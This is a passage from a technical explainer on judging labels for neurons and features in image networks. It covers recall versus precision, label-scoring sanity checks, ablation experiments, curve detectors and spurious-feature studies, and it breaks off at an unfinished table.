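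The researchers also prove that knowing the images with the highest and lowest responses can't guarantee good predictions for other images. For any neuron and any method of prediction, another possible neuron has the same two extreme images and the same two extreme responses, but the method's largest error on it is at least:

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Here f_max and f_min are the highest and lowest responses. Someone who always guessed the midpoint between them would do no worse. This is a worst-case result, and optimised images can still be useful, since the participants who scored 82 per cent with them clearly learned something about the neurons. But because of the worst case, a label based only on extreme images needs further evidence.

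Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining the visualisations with dataset photographs. They add that a dishonest developer can also manipulate which photographs activate a neuron most. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer should therefore measure the neuron's responses to a wide range of images, including many that don't activate it strongly.

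## How can a vague or partial label be detected?

Researchers can measure how far a label fits a neuron by testing it on pictures other than the neuron's top images. A label can fail in four ways:

- It is too broad. MILAN's label "similar color patterns" fits most sets of pictures, whatever neuron they come from.
- It is too narrow, like "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats.
- It names only one of the things that a polysemantic neuron responds to, like "trees" for the neuron that responds to both plaid shirts and trees.
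- It is true only of the strongest responses, while weaker ones have a different cause.

Oikarinen and colleagues consider a label too narrow when it covers only one of a neuron's several meanings, because it misses some of the images that excite the neuron. They consider a label too broad when it leaves out context, such as "bird" for a neuron that responds only to flying birds. Measuring recall and precision on the right images can therefore reveal most failures.

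### Recall, precision and correlation

Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of the 10,000 images in a probing dataset, and 90 of those show dogs. An annotator who sees these 100 images will probably write "dog". But the dataset contains 1,000 images of dogs, and the neuron doesn't respond to 910 of them. The label's recall is 90 per cent (90/100), but its precision is 9 per cent (90/1,000). Anyone who used the label to predict that the neuron would respond to a new picture of a dog would usually be wrong.

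Intersection over union, the overlap score that Network Dissection uses for image regions, also works for whole images. It divides the images that both excite the neuron and show a dog by the images that do either: 90/(100 + 1,000 − 90), or about 0.09. For yes-or-no data, the correlation is:

ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is the share of images that excite the neuron (0.01), p₂ the share that show a dog (0.1) and p₁₂ the share that do both (0.009). The result is about 0.27.

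The table compares "dog" with three other labels for the same invented neuron.

| Label | Images that show it | Of these, images that excite the neuron | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 3,000 | 98 | 98% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| dog | 1,000 | 90 | 90% | 9% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| terrier | 120 | 80 | 80% | 67% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Yorkshire terrier | 20 | 20 | 20% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.45 |

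Recall is highest for "animal" and precision is highest for "Yorkshire terrier". The two combined measures are highest for "terrier", the most useful label for predicting the neuron's responses.

Zhou and colleagues called recall "precision" because they treated the neuron as a detector and the attribute as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction and the neuron's response as the truth, but note that the choice is arbitrary. Intersection over union and correlation are the same whichever is treated as the truth.

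The formulas show why judging top images can measure only recall. Let aᵢ be 1 if image i excites the neuron and 0 if it doesn't, and let cᵢ be 1 if most raters say that the image shows the attribute:

recall = Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

precision = Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ

An image that doesn't excite the neuron adds zero to both sums in the recall formula, so raters don't need to see it to calculate recall. Precision, however, requires the sum of cᵢ over the whole dataset, including the 910 dogs that leave the neuron inactive. If raters see only the top images, using more raters or more careful ones can't provide that sum.

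### Why vague labels do well

Raters easily agree on vague labels because such labels rarely conflict with anything. When asked whether "patterns" fits a set of pictures, raters can nearly always say yes. In free-text studies, a word with little content can even score higher than informative labels, as "depictions" did on MILANNOTATIONS.

But a label that fits many pictures can't predict a neuron that responds to few. If p₁ is the share of images that excite the neuron and p₂ the share that fit the label, with p₂ the larger, then precision can't exceed p₁/p₂. The correlation can't exceed:

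√[p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))]

For a neuron that responds to 1 per cent of images, a label that fits half of all images has a precision of at most 2 per cent and a correlation of at most 0.10, even if its recall is perfect.

A small experiment in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* suggests that people also predict better from more detailed labels. Sixteen participants described what a feature, a learned combination of neurons, responds to, and then predicted its responses to 20 new pictures. Six of the pictures did not activate the feature at all. The seven participants who correctly identified all or almost all of these six as inactive had written more detailed descriptions than the others. The study covered only two features, and more careful participants may simply have done better at both tasks.

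### Two sanity checks for scores

A score for labels should fall when a correct label becomes too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests of whether scores do this. The missing labels test randomly removes half of the images from the list of those that show the correct attribute. The extra labels test adds randomly chosen images until the list is twice as long. To pass, a score must fall noticeably for more than 90 per cent of neurons in both tests. This must hold both for real units in vision and language models and for idealised neurons that match their label perfectly.

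For the "dog" label, removing half the images from the list would lower recall from 90 to 45 per cent but leave precision at about 9 per cent. Doubling the list would roughly halve precision but raise recall slightly, because a few of the added images would excite the neuron by chance. Either change would lower the correlation from 0.27 to about 0.18.

The table gives the share of real units for which selected scores fell.

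| Score | Half the images removed | List doubled | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation on the whole dataset | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

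Of the 18 scores tested, only five passed. Besides correlation and intersection over union, they were:

- the F1-score, which combines precision and recall and always ranks labels in the same order as intersection over union
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises both quantities over all possible cut-offs.

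Most failures occur because attributes and strong responses are rare. Accuracy, the share of all images on which label and neuron match, is 91 per cent for "dog" in the example, but a label that fits no image would score 99 per cent. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image that excites the neuron fits the label better than a randomly chosen image that doesn't excite it, with ties counting half. It slightly favours "dog", the worse label, which scores 0.904 against 0.898 for "terrier".

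Researchers often save work by testing a label on a mixture of top images and random ones, but this hides the difference between the two labels. If half the images in the sample excite the neuron, the expected correlation is about 0.81 for both labels, because the sample contains far too few of the dogs that the neuron ignores.

Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether the scores could find the right label for neurons with a known meaning, such as those in a classifier's last layer. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88, where 1 means that every correct pairing of neuron and label outranked every incorrect one. Recall reached only 0.67. Passing the two sanity checks is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but can change considerably when the neuron's average activation changes.

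### Are there object detectors?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, show how much the choice of measure affects conclusions about real neurons. They examined about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. Among the measures they compared were:

- **Top-60 recall**, the share of the 60 top-activating images that belong to one class. Zhou and colleagues had required more than 75 per cent.
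- **Class selectivity**, (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class and μ₂ its average on all other images.
- **Strict hit rate**, the share of a class's images that excite the unit more than every image from any other class does.
- **Maximum informedness**, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate at the threshold where this difference is largest. The hit rate is the share of the class above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images above it.

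One unit that looked like an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies was a poor guide to whether a picture showed one. Monarchs made up 59 of its top 60 images, and its class selectivity was 0.92. But those 59 were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 Monarchs, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all. Its maximum informedness was 0.82. Gale and colleagues report that, at the threshold giving that score, more than 99 per cent of the images that activated the unit were not Monarchs, though a score of 0.82 implies slightly less, at most about 98.7 per cent.

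The share of false alarms is so large partly because Monarchs are rare. If a unit responds to every Monarch and to a tenth of the other images, it produces about 72,000 false alarms for 1,241 hits. These false alarms lower informedness only slightly, because it compares rates instead of numbers of images. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses most Monarchs. The highest strict hit rate that Gale and colleagues found for any unit was 8 per cent.

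The Monarch unit is in a fully connected layer, but the researchers found similar problems with three units that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors in GoogLeNet and VGG-16, another convolutional network. None reached the 75 per cent criterion on ImageNet, and at least one had no top images from the class being tested. But ImageNet gives each photograph only one class, so a bus in the background of a picture classed as "traffic light" would count as a false alarm.

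The study also shows that people can agree on a label that doesn't match a neuron's responses. Five or six people looked at 100 generated images for each unit and said whether they had an object in common. In the last convolutional layer, at least 80 per cent of them said yes for only 4.3 per cent of the units. For those units, about 90 per cent of the names agreed, but the names matched the object in the most strongly activating photograph only about 34 per cent of the time. That estimate is imprecise because it comes from only about 11 units.

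A detector can be useful without being perfect, and Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that "object detector" might be reasonable for a unit that responds to most images of an object, with more hits than false alarms. They also acknowledge that some units respond to features that are more common in one class than in others. Such a unit could still help the network, because later layers combine evidence from many units. But someone who concludes from one active unit that the picture shows a Monarch will usually be wrong.

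The airplane neuron with 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy may be a similar case. Its high accuracy is compatible with the many false alarms. If its error rate were the same for photographs with and without airplanes, and one photograph in 100 showed an airplane, only about 6 per cent of the photographs above the cut-off would show one.

### Labelling images at every response level

Researchers can check whether a label holds beyond a neuron's strongest responses by labelling images from its whole range of activation, as Cammarata did for a curve detector. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) extended this method to CLIP, a model that handles both pictures and text. For that paper, Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images by hand to plot the probability of each kind of content at each level of activation. The plots covered neurons associated with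 regions of the world, Donald Trump and mental health.

The meaning of some neurons changed abruptly between medium and strong activations, which a label based only on top images would miss. Goh and colleagues also found that negative values, which the network normally replaces with zero, often had a recognisable meaning of their own.

Pictures that activate a neuron can look unrelated but share a theme. OpenAI describes a CLIP neuron that responds to spiders, to the printed word "spider" and to Spider-Man, in costume or as a drawing. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* places this neuron in a convolutional version of CLIP. "Photographs of spiders" would be too narrow a label, and an annotator who looked only for shared shapes and colours might wrongly conclude that the neuron is polysemantic.

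Labelling weak responses as well as strong ones also lets researchers estimate precision without judging the whole dataset. In the dog example, raters could judge the 100 images that excite the neuron and a random 200 of the remaining 9,900. If 90 of the first group and 18 of the second show dogs, an estimated 0.09 × 9,900 = 891 dog images leave the neuron inactive. Precision is then about 90/(90 + 891), or 9 per cent, which is close to the true value and requires only 300 judgements. For a rare attribute, researchers would need a larger sample or the importance sampling used in *Beyond Top Activations*.

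### Searching for new pictures by name

Another way to find images that fit a label is to search for its name. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* did this for 64 neurons in a network that classifies ten kinds of scene. The neurons are in a dense layer after the convolutional ones. Their labels came from concept induction, which uses formal logic to find a category that includes the images that activate a neuron and excludes the images that don't. It chose from about two million categories derived from Wikipedia.

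The researchers entered each label into Google Images and collected up to 200 pictures. They ran 80 per cent of these through the network and confirmed the label if at least 80 per cent of those activated the neuron. They used the remaining pictures to test whether the neuron responded more strongly to its own label's pictures than to those for other labels. Of 20 confirmed labels, 19 passed the second test.

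For one confirmed label, "crosswalk", 91 per cent of the crosswalk pictures in the second test activated the neuron, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Many of the crosswalk pictures that didn't activate it were computer-generated. Pictures found for "fire hydrant" and "road, car" also activated the neuron, which suggests that it responds to street scenes more generally. The test also can't rule out "horizontal lines", because the comparison pictures came from labels for other neurons in the network, not from searches for window blinds or ruled paper.

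The confirmation rule may be much more lenient than the paper suggests. As described, it counts a picture as activating a neuron only if the response reaches 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum, which would be 8.72 for the crosswalk neuron. If 91 per cent of the crosswalk pictures had reached that threshold, their average activation would have been at least 7.9, but the paper reports 4.17. The percentages fit the other published figures better if any activation above zero counted.

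The rule also depends only on precision, so it can confirm nearly any label for a neuron that responds to nearly everything. Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler, in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, repeated the method on five sets of scenes. In one extreme case, a neuron labelled "counter and bulletin board" was activated by 97.5 per cent of the matching pictures, but also by 96.9 per cent of the others. The second test rejected this label. Each set produced between seven and 19 statistically supported labels.

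Akkamahadevi and colleagues also report that the label for neuron 22 changed from "skyscraper" to "bus and autobus" after they retrained the network. Training starts from random values, so neuron 22 may have a different function in the new network, and the new label doesn't necessarily mean that the labelling method is unreliable.

A label can pass the second test and still be too narrow or too broad. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) gives results for scene labels, apparently on the same network as the original study, judging by the neuron numbers and themes. The table compares these results with those for the original object labels. Each pair of figures gives the percentage of matching pictures that activated the neuron, followed by the percentage of other pictures that did.

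| Neuron | Object label | Matching / other | Scene label | Matching / other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk | 91% / 29% | street scene | 90% / 30% |
| 3 | night table | 100% / 56% | bedroom | 98% / 63% |
| 8 | shower stall, cistern | 100% / 54% | bathroom | 100% / 44% |
| 30 | teapot, saucepan | 85% / 50% | kitchen | 86% / 39% |

The object and scene labels do about equally well, probably because pictures of night tables usually show bedrooms. To tell the labels apart, researchers would need pictures that fit only one of them, such as a night table in a furniture shop and a bedroom without a night table.

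*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) proposes giving users an error margin with each label, based on how likely an image that activates the neuron is to show the attribute. This is a sensible way to communicate false alarms, but the margin depends on how common the attribute is. Given the figures for the crosswalk neuron, the likelihood is 76 per cent if half of all images show crosswalks, but 14 per cent if one in 20 does.

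### Neurons with several meanings

Suppose a polysemantic neuron responds to 60 of the 80 terriers in a dataset, 40 of its 50 buses and nothing else. "Terrier" then has a recall of 60 per cent and "bus" 40 per cent, although both have high precision. One solution is the compound label "terrier or bus", which has a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 77 per cent. Its intersection over union is 0.77, compared with 0.50 for "terrier" alone. A compound label can also use "and" to narrow a label that is too broad, as in "bird and sky" for a neuron that responds to flying birds.

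Researchers should test compound labels on new images, because each added term gives the label another chance to fit the original images by accident. They should also require each term to improve a score that combines precision and recall, because adding a term with "or" can never lower recall.

A compound label treats all its terms alike, even if the neuron responds strongly to terriers and weakly to buses. A weighted label, such as those produced by Linear Explanations, gives each term a number:

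predicted activation = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Here cⱼ indicates whether the image shows attribute j, and wⱼ is how much that attribute adds to the activation. This formula also helps when a label fits only the strongest responses, because the cause of the weaker ones can have its own term. People could mark which attributes each image shows and let a program estimate the weights from the measured activations, since the weights would be hard to guess from the images alone.

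### Are sparse-autoencoder features easier to label?

Instead of writing a more complicated label, researchers can look for something simpler to label, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, which Gorton used on InceptionV1. The autoencoder computes the features from a layer's activations, then reconstructs the activations from them:

z = σ(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b

Here x is the list of activations for an image or part of one, z is the list of feature activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b so that x̂ is close to x. The function σ keeps most features at or near zero, often with the help of a penalty during training. There are usually many more features than neurons, so terriers and buses can each have their own feature even if they share a neuron.

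*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), the best human comparison of features with neurons, tested 481 people on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. It obtained features by a related method, matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. In a two-picture task adapted from Borowski and colleagues, participants did consistently better with features than with neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

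This is good evidence that features have more coherent top images, but participants did not write labels. The researchers learned ten features from each neuron's top 300 images and tested only the one that was most often the strongest, which may cover only one of the neuron's meanings.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also reports that principal components of AlexNet's activations have an advantage over neurons. These components are the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in a layer. The random rotation that Zhou and colleagues tested on AlexNet matched fewer concepts than the original neurons, so the benefit depends on which combinations are chosen.

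People have also labelled sparse-autoencoder features, though without comparing them with neurons. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about features of six vision transformers. Some participants clicked where they expected a feature to respond in a new picture. Their median scores ranged from 71 to 86 across the six models, where 50 is chance. Others described the feature in their own words. The similarity between different people's descriptions ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, where 1 means identical.

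Of the six models, participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but agreed least about them, so an annotator's confidence is a poor substitute for a test. Descriptions were better for models whose features responded to small, well-defined regions, although six models are too few to establish a general rule. The researchers also scored how well each description fitted the feature's top images. Like recall, this score can't show whether a description is too broad.

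The same study found a weakness in experiments where people choose between two pictures. When the researchers replaced a neuron's top images with uninformative ones from the middle of its activation range, participants still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 54 per cent for a vision transformer. They could sometimes rule out the wrong picture because it resembled the images that activated the neuron least. Choosing correctly doesn't prove that someone knows what a neuron responds to.

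Sparse autoencoders can also create new labelling problems. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes three. An attribute such as "striped belly" may split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A general feature may stop responding to special cases that have their own features, so a "dog" feature might not respond to terriers. Attributes that often occur together may merge into one feature.

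To test for such problems, Klotz and colleagues matched features to attributes that people had already annotated, allowing several features per attribute. They then generated pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. Their two scores were the only ones tested that reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Autoencoders with more features matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to the edited images, so they recommend a moderate number of features.

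*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* tested feature labels by using them to predict the features' responses. The researchers trained 27 autoencoders, which reconstructed the original activations well. A language model then labelled the features from captions of image patches and predicted their responses from the labels. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Captions that omit visual details may explain some of the low correlations. The scores may also overrate broad labels, because half of the test images were those that activated the feature most strongly.

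When 16 people did the same task directly from pictures, most of them identified the themes of the two features, "branches" and "water". Their predictions had average correlations of 0.51 and 0.63 with the actual responses, below the language model's 0.66 and 0.88. People who can name a feature's theme may still be unable to predict how strongly the feature will respond to a new picture.

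## When does a label explain what the network does?

Even a label that accurately predicts a neuron's responses may not explain the network's decisions. Suppose a classifier calls a photograph "street", and a neuron labelled "crosswalk" was active. The conclusion that the network chose "street" because of the crosswalk depends on three further premises:

- The neuron affects the output. Later layers may give its activation almost no weight.
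- The crosswalk drives the effect, and not something that tends to accompany it, such as asphalt or parallel stripes.
- Other neurons don't compensate. If several of them detect crosswalks or traffic, the network might have chosen "street" without this one.

For neurons in the last hidden layer, simple arithmetic shows the effect on the output. The network calculates its score for class k as:

scoreₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼaⱼ + bₖ

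Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wₖⱼ is the neuron's weight for class k, and bₖ is a constant. The neuron contributes exactly wₖⱼaⱼ to the class score. Activations in earlier layers pass through further processing, so researchers usually have to change them and observe the result to measure their effect. Neither calculating a neuron's contribution nor changing its activation shows what the neuron was responding to.

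### Removing neurons from a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues ranked all 512 neurons in the layer by how much ablating each one hurt the network's recognition of ski resorts in training photographs. The top four were labelled snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers also ablated larger groups of neurons and tested the network on new photographs.

| Neurons removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scene classes (chance 0.27%) |
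|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent on average. This is strong evidence that small groups of neurons matter for particular classes and that the remaining neurons can't fully compensate. The researchers did not retrain the network, so it might still have learned to classify these scenes without the removed neurons.

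We learn much less about the labels from this experiment. Bau and colleagues selected the neurons for their effect on accuracy, and the labels came from a program that marks objects in images. The labels make sense for ski resorts, but "trees" and "houses" would also fit many other scenes. A stricter test would use the labels to predict which classes lose the most accuracy, and check whether shuffled labels predict this less well.

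Bau and colleagues selected neurons by label in a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 neurons that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3 per cent, while buildings stayed intact. This result supports the labels as well as the neurons' importance, because the researchers measured the effect on trees. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other neurons must also help to produce trees. But neurons in a generator help to draw objects rather than detect them, so the result doesn't show that labels in a classifier are equally reliable.

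Labels that suit ordinary photographs can also fail on unusual ones. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort in ways people could not see, and the classifier mistook it for a bedroom. Neurons labelled snow and mountain responded less, and neurons labelled bed and sofa responded more, although the picture contained no furniture. Those neurons help to explain the error, but it would be false to say that a bed in the picture caused it.

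A neuron's preference for a class is a poor guide to its importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a neuron's class selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any class from removing it. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), the class that loses accuracy is not always the one the neuron prefers, and gains in other classes can hide the loss. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that accuracy on some classes improved after ablation.

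Researchers who remove a neuron to test its label should report the effect on each class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing one neuron barely changed overall accuracy but significantly reduced accuracy on some classes. A small effect doesn't prove that the network ignores a neuron, though. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that several neurons may do the same job, in which case removing any one does little harm. Removing them together would reveal their combined role.

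### Deleting neurons that respond to text

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* provides the clearest test of whether labels can identify neurons with a particular effect. The researchers trained a ResNet18 on ten classes of photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in the corner. On the test photographs, they wrote a random class name, which was usually wrong. The network classified 58.8 per cent of these correctly, compared with 69.9 per cent of photographs without misleading text.

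MILAN, the program trained on human labels, labelled 1,024 neurons in the network, and 300 of the labels contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers ranked these 300 neurons by how much removing each one hurt accuracy on photographs without misleading text, and deleted the least important first. Deleting 13 neurons raised accuracy on photographs with misleading text by 4.9 points, to 63.7 per cent.

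The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the misleading photographs to decide how many neurons to delete. When they chose the number without using those photographs, they deleted eight neurons and gained 3.1 points. The labels still seem to have helped, since ranking all neurons in the same way, regardless of label, produced a gain of less than one point.

The result supports the premises that the deleted neurons affected the output and that they passed on at least some of the misleading words' influence. It doesn't show that "text" is the most accurate label, since "thin strokes" or "high-contrast marks" might have selected the same neurons. It also gives little evidence about the other 287 text neurons. After the deletion, the network still made more errors than on photographs without misleading text, so other neurons probably continued to pass on the words'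 influence.

In another experiment, accuracy fell faster when the researchers started by ablating neurons whose labels contained many adjectives than when they ablated neurons in random order. They conclude that neurons for attributes are relatively important. But these neurons are most common in early layers, where damage affects all later layers, so their position may explain the result. Comparing neurons within the same layer would be fairer.

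The names of a network's output classes can mislead too. ImageNet's "amphibian" class contains amphibious vehicles. When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network predicted "amphibian". They linked this apparent error to a neuron whose label mentioned both animals and vehicles, but the network may have made a reasonable guess about the pasted object.

### The case for curve detectors

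*Curve Detectors* makes the fullest case for a label. It argues that ten neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves rather than to something that accompanies them, and that a curve's size and colour have little effect on the response. It also argues that the neurons have no other significant function and that together they respond to curves in every orientation.

The neuron that Cammarata tested by blind sorting is active in only about 11 per cent of cases, and usually weakly. Strong responses are so rare that most of the images sorted as curves would activate it weakly or not at all, partly because of sorting errors. To judge which responses matter most, the researchers weighted each activation level a by its probability p(a):

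contribution of level a = a × p(a)

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the neuron's average output. The researchers attribute the rest to sorting errors and noisy images. That is plausible, since Cammarata had missed subtle curves, but the neuron could still be performing a minor second function in some of these images.

To test what the neuron detects, the researchers drew simple curves, some of which activated it 24 standard deviations above its average. This is hard to explain if the neuron detects clocks. An annotator working only from photographs might reasonably have labelled it "clocks", because many of the pictures that activate it most strongly show clocks.

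Drawings also let the researchers vary one property at a time. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference to the neuron's response. Sharp angles activated the neuron less than curves did, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. But tiny changes in orientation or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations, so the label doesn't predict the exact strength of the response.

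The researchers tested orientation by rotating photographs that activated one of the neurons. Its response gradually faded, and the neuron for the next orientation responded instead. This is good evidence that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same shape.

A curve detector's connection weights help to explain why it responds to curves. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Zoom In* that simpler curve detectors in the previous layer excite a neuron when their orientation matches its own, and inhibit it when their orientation is opposite. The excitatory weights are arranged along a curve. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this pattern in *Curve Circuits* to set the weights of new neurons by hand. These neurons responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations. Many smaller weights in the original network remain unexplained.

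Later layers use the neurons as the label would predict, to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. This is evidence of how the network uses the neurons, as well as what they respond to. But none of these tests measures how much the network's recognition of any class depends on them. There is good evidence that such a neuron helps to detect circles, but it would take a further experiment to show that the network recognised a clock because of it.

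The researchers expected the study to take a week, but it took months. Even at one month for every ten neurons, studying the 1,056 neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 would take almost nine years. The researchers argue that this much effort is rarely necessary, because feature visualisations and photographs usually reveal a neuron's main function at a glance. The full study supports their first impression of curve detectors, but one success doesn't show how often first impressions are right.

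Curves are unusually easy to draw and rotate. Researchers would need a three-dimensional model of a dog to test a dog-head detector in the same way. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tests become laborious for complex features, and that polysemantic neurons are a major obstacle. One neuron in the next layer seemed to detect upward curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other orientations. Photographs suggested that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

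Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in other networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet), but call this evidence anecdotal. The ten neurons also don't contain everything that their layer encodes about curves. Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to find further curve detectors, for orientations that fall between those the ten neurons detect. Ablating the ten neurons might therefore underestimate how much the network relies on curves.

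### Is the feature part of the object?

An auditor may also want to know whether a network relies on the right things. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked crowd workers whether features important for a class are part of the object ("core") or merely tend to appear with it ("spurious"). They used neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because people find the neurons of such networks easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five neurons with the highest value of:

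average activation on images assigned to the class × weight for the class

This gave 1,160 neuron-class pairs. For each pair, workers saw five top-activating images that the network had assigned to the class, with the responding regions highlighted, and versions altered to activate the neuron more strongly. They also saw the name and definition of the class and three example photographs. Workers decided whether the highlighted region showed part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They also had to rate their confidence and give a reason, and the researchers rejected short or generic reasons.

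Five workers judged each pair. A feature counted as spurious if at least three chose either "separate object" or "background", even if neither answer had a majority on its own. The workers judged 160 features spurious and 1,000 core, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. The reported workload doesn't fit this design, because 205 workers averaging 5.66 tasks each would make only 1,160 judgements, whereas five votes per pair would require 5,800.

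Workers' answers depended strongly on how a spurious feature was defined. The researchers first defined it as something that could be removed without changing what the object is. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for dogs, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. In the final instructions, the researchers instead asked whether the feature was part of the object.

A second group of workers checked whether the highlighting stayed consistent. For each spurious feature, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of the class that activated the neuron most. Workers compared the five images with the highest activation to the five with the lowest, and for 152 of the 160 features a majority said that the highlighted regions showed the same thing. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes and drew the images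 from a set of 260 per feature instead of 65. Workers judged the highlighting consistent for 96.5 per cent of core features but only 86.8 per cent of spurious ones. These checks support using the highlighting on more images, but don't test whether the workers classified the features correctly.

Singla and Feizi tested whether the features mattered to a standard ResNet-50 by adding noise to the highlighted regions. For the class "drake" (a male duck), the network's normal accuracy was 95.4 per cent. Noise in any spurious region, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5 points, while noise in any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Water may cover more of the picture than a head does, but the researchers found similar trends when they equalised the amount of noise. The experiment shows that the network depends on those regions, but not which of its neurons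 are responsible, because the labelled neurons belong to a different network.

If workers call a dog's limbs spurious, an audit based on these judgements would report a legitimate feature as a flaw, and it would miss a shortcut if they called graffiti part of a freight car. A judgement can also be right for one class and wrong for another. Singla and colleagues found a neuron, probably for mountains, that is core for "volcano" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot". They also note that spurious features can be useful, for example when a flame is so bright that it hides the matchstick.

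The choice of neurons can cause omissions that workers cannot correct. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Salient ImageNet studies missed bird feeders for "hummingbird", plants for "koala" and graffiti for "freight car". The instructions to workers had used graffiti on a freight car as an example of something that is not part of the object. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the five neurons selected for a class often responded to similar images, so less common features could be missed. They instead examined combinations of neurons chosen to capture different kinds of variation within each class.

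They also used a stricter criterion, calling a spurious feature harmful only if it can trigger the class without the object. They collected real photographs that showed the feature without the object. Four networks classified pictures of bird feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", including some that showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class. The object itself could not have caused these predictions. But the researchers selected the pictures because the networks had misclassified them, so the collection shows that such errors happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

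Neuhaus and colleagues then removed the positive contribution of the harmful combinations from the class scores. For one network, the average AUC for telling real examples of a class from pictures showing only the spurious feature rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.6 points. Together, the two experiments come close to a full explanation, because the feature triggered the class and removing the combinations weakened the effect. The exact label remains uncertain, because many of the pictures found for the "bird feeder" combination showed red flowers, which parts of hummingbird feeders imitate.

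### What researchers can say about a neuron

Researchers can test all three premises together by changing the picture and the neuron separately. Let x be a street photograph with a crosswalk, and x′ the same photograph with the crosswalk edited out. If s is the network's score for "street", the total effect of the crosswalk is:

s(x) − s(x′)

The researchers then run the original photograph again, but replace the neuron's activation map with the one from x′. If s* is the new score, the part of the effect that depends on the neuron is:

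s(x) − s*(x)

If removing the crosswalk from the image lowers the network's score by 2 points and replacing this neuron's activation map lowers it by 0.5, about a quarter of the effect depends on this neuron. Replacing the maps of several neurons together would show whether others compensate. The researchers should also replace the crosswalk with other horizontal stripes. If the neuron's response and the score hardly change, "horizontal stripes" is a better explanation than "crosswalk".

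The table shows which claims each kind of evidence supports. Each claim applies only to the network and the kinds of pictures the researchers tested.

| Evidence | Justified wording |
|---|---|
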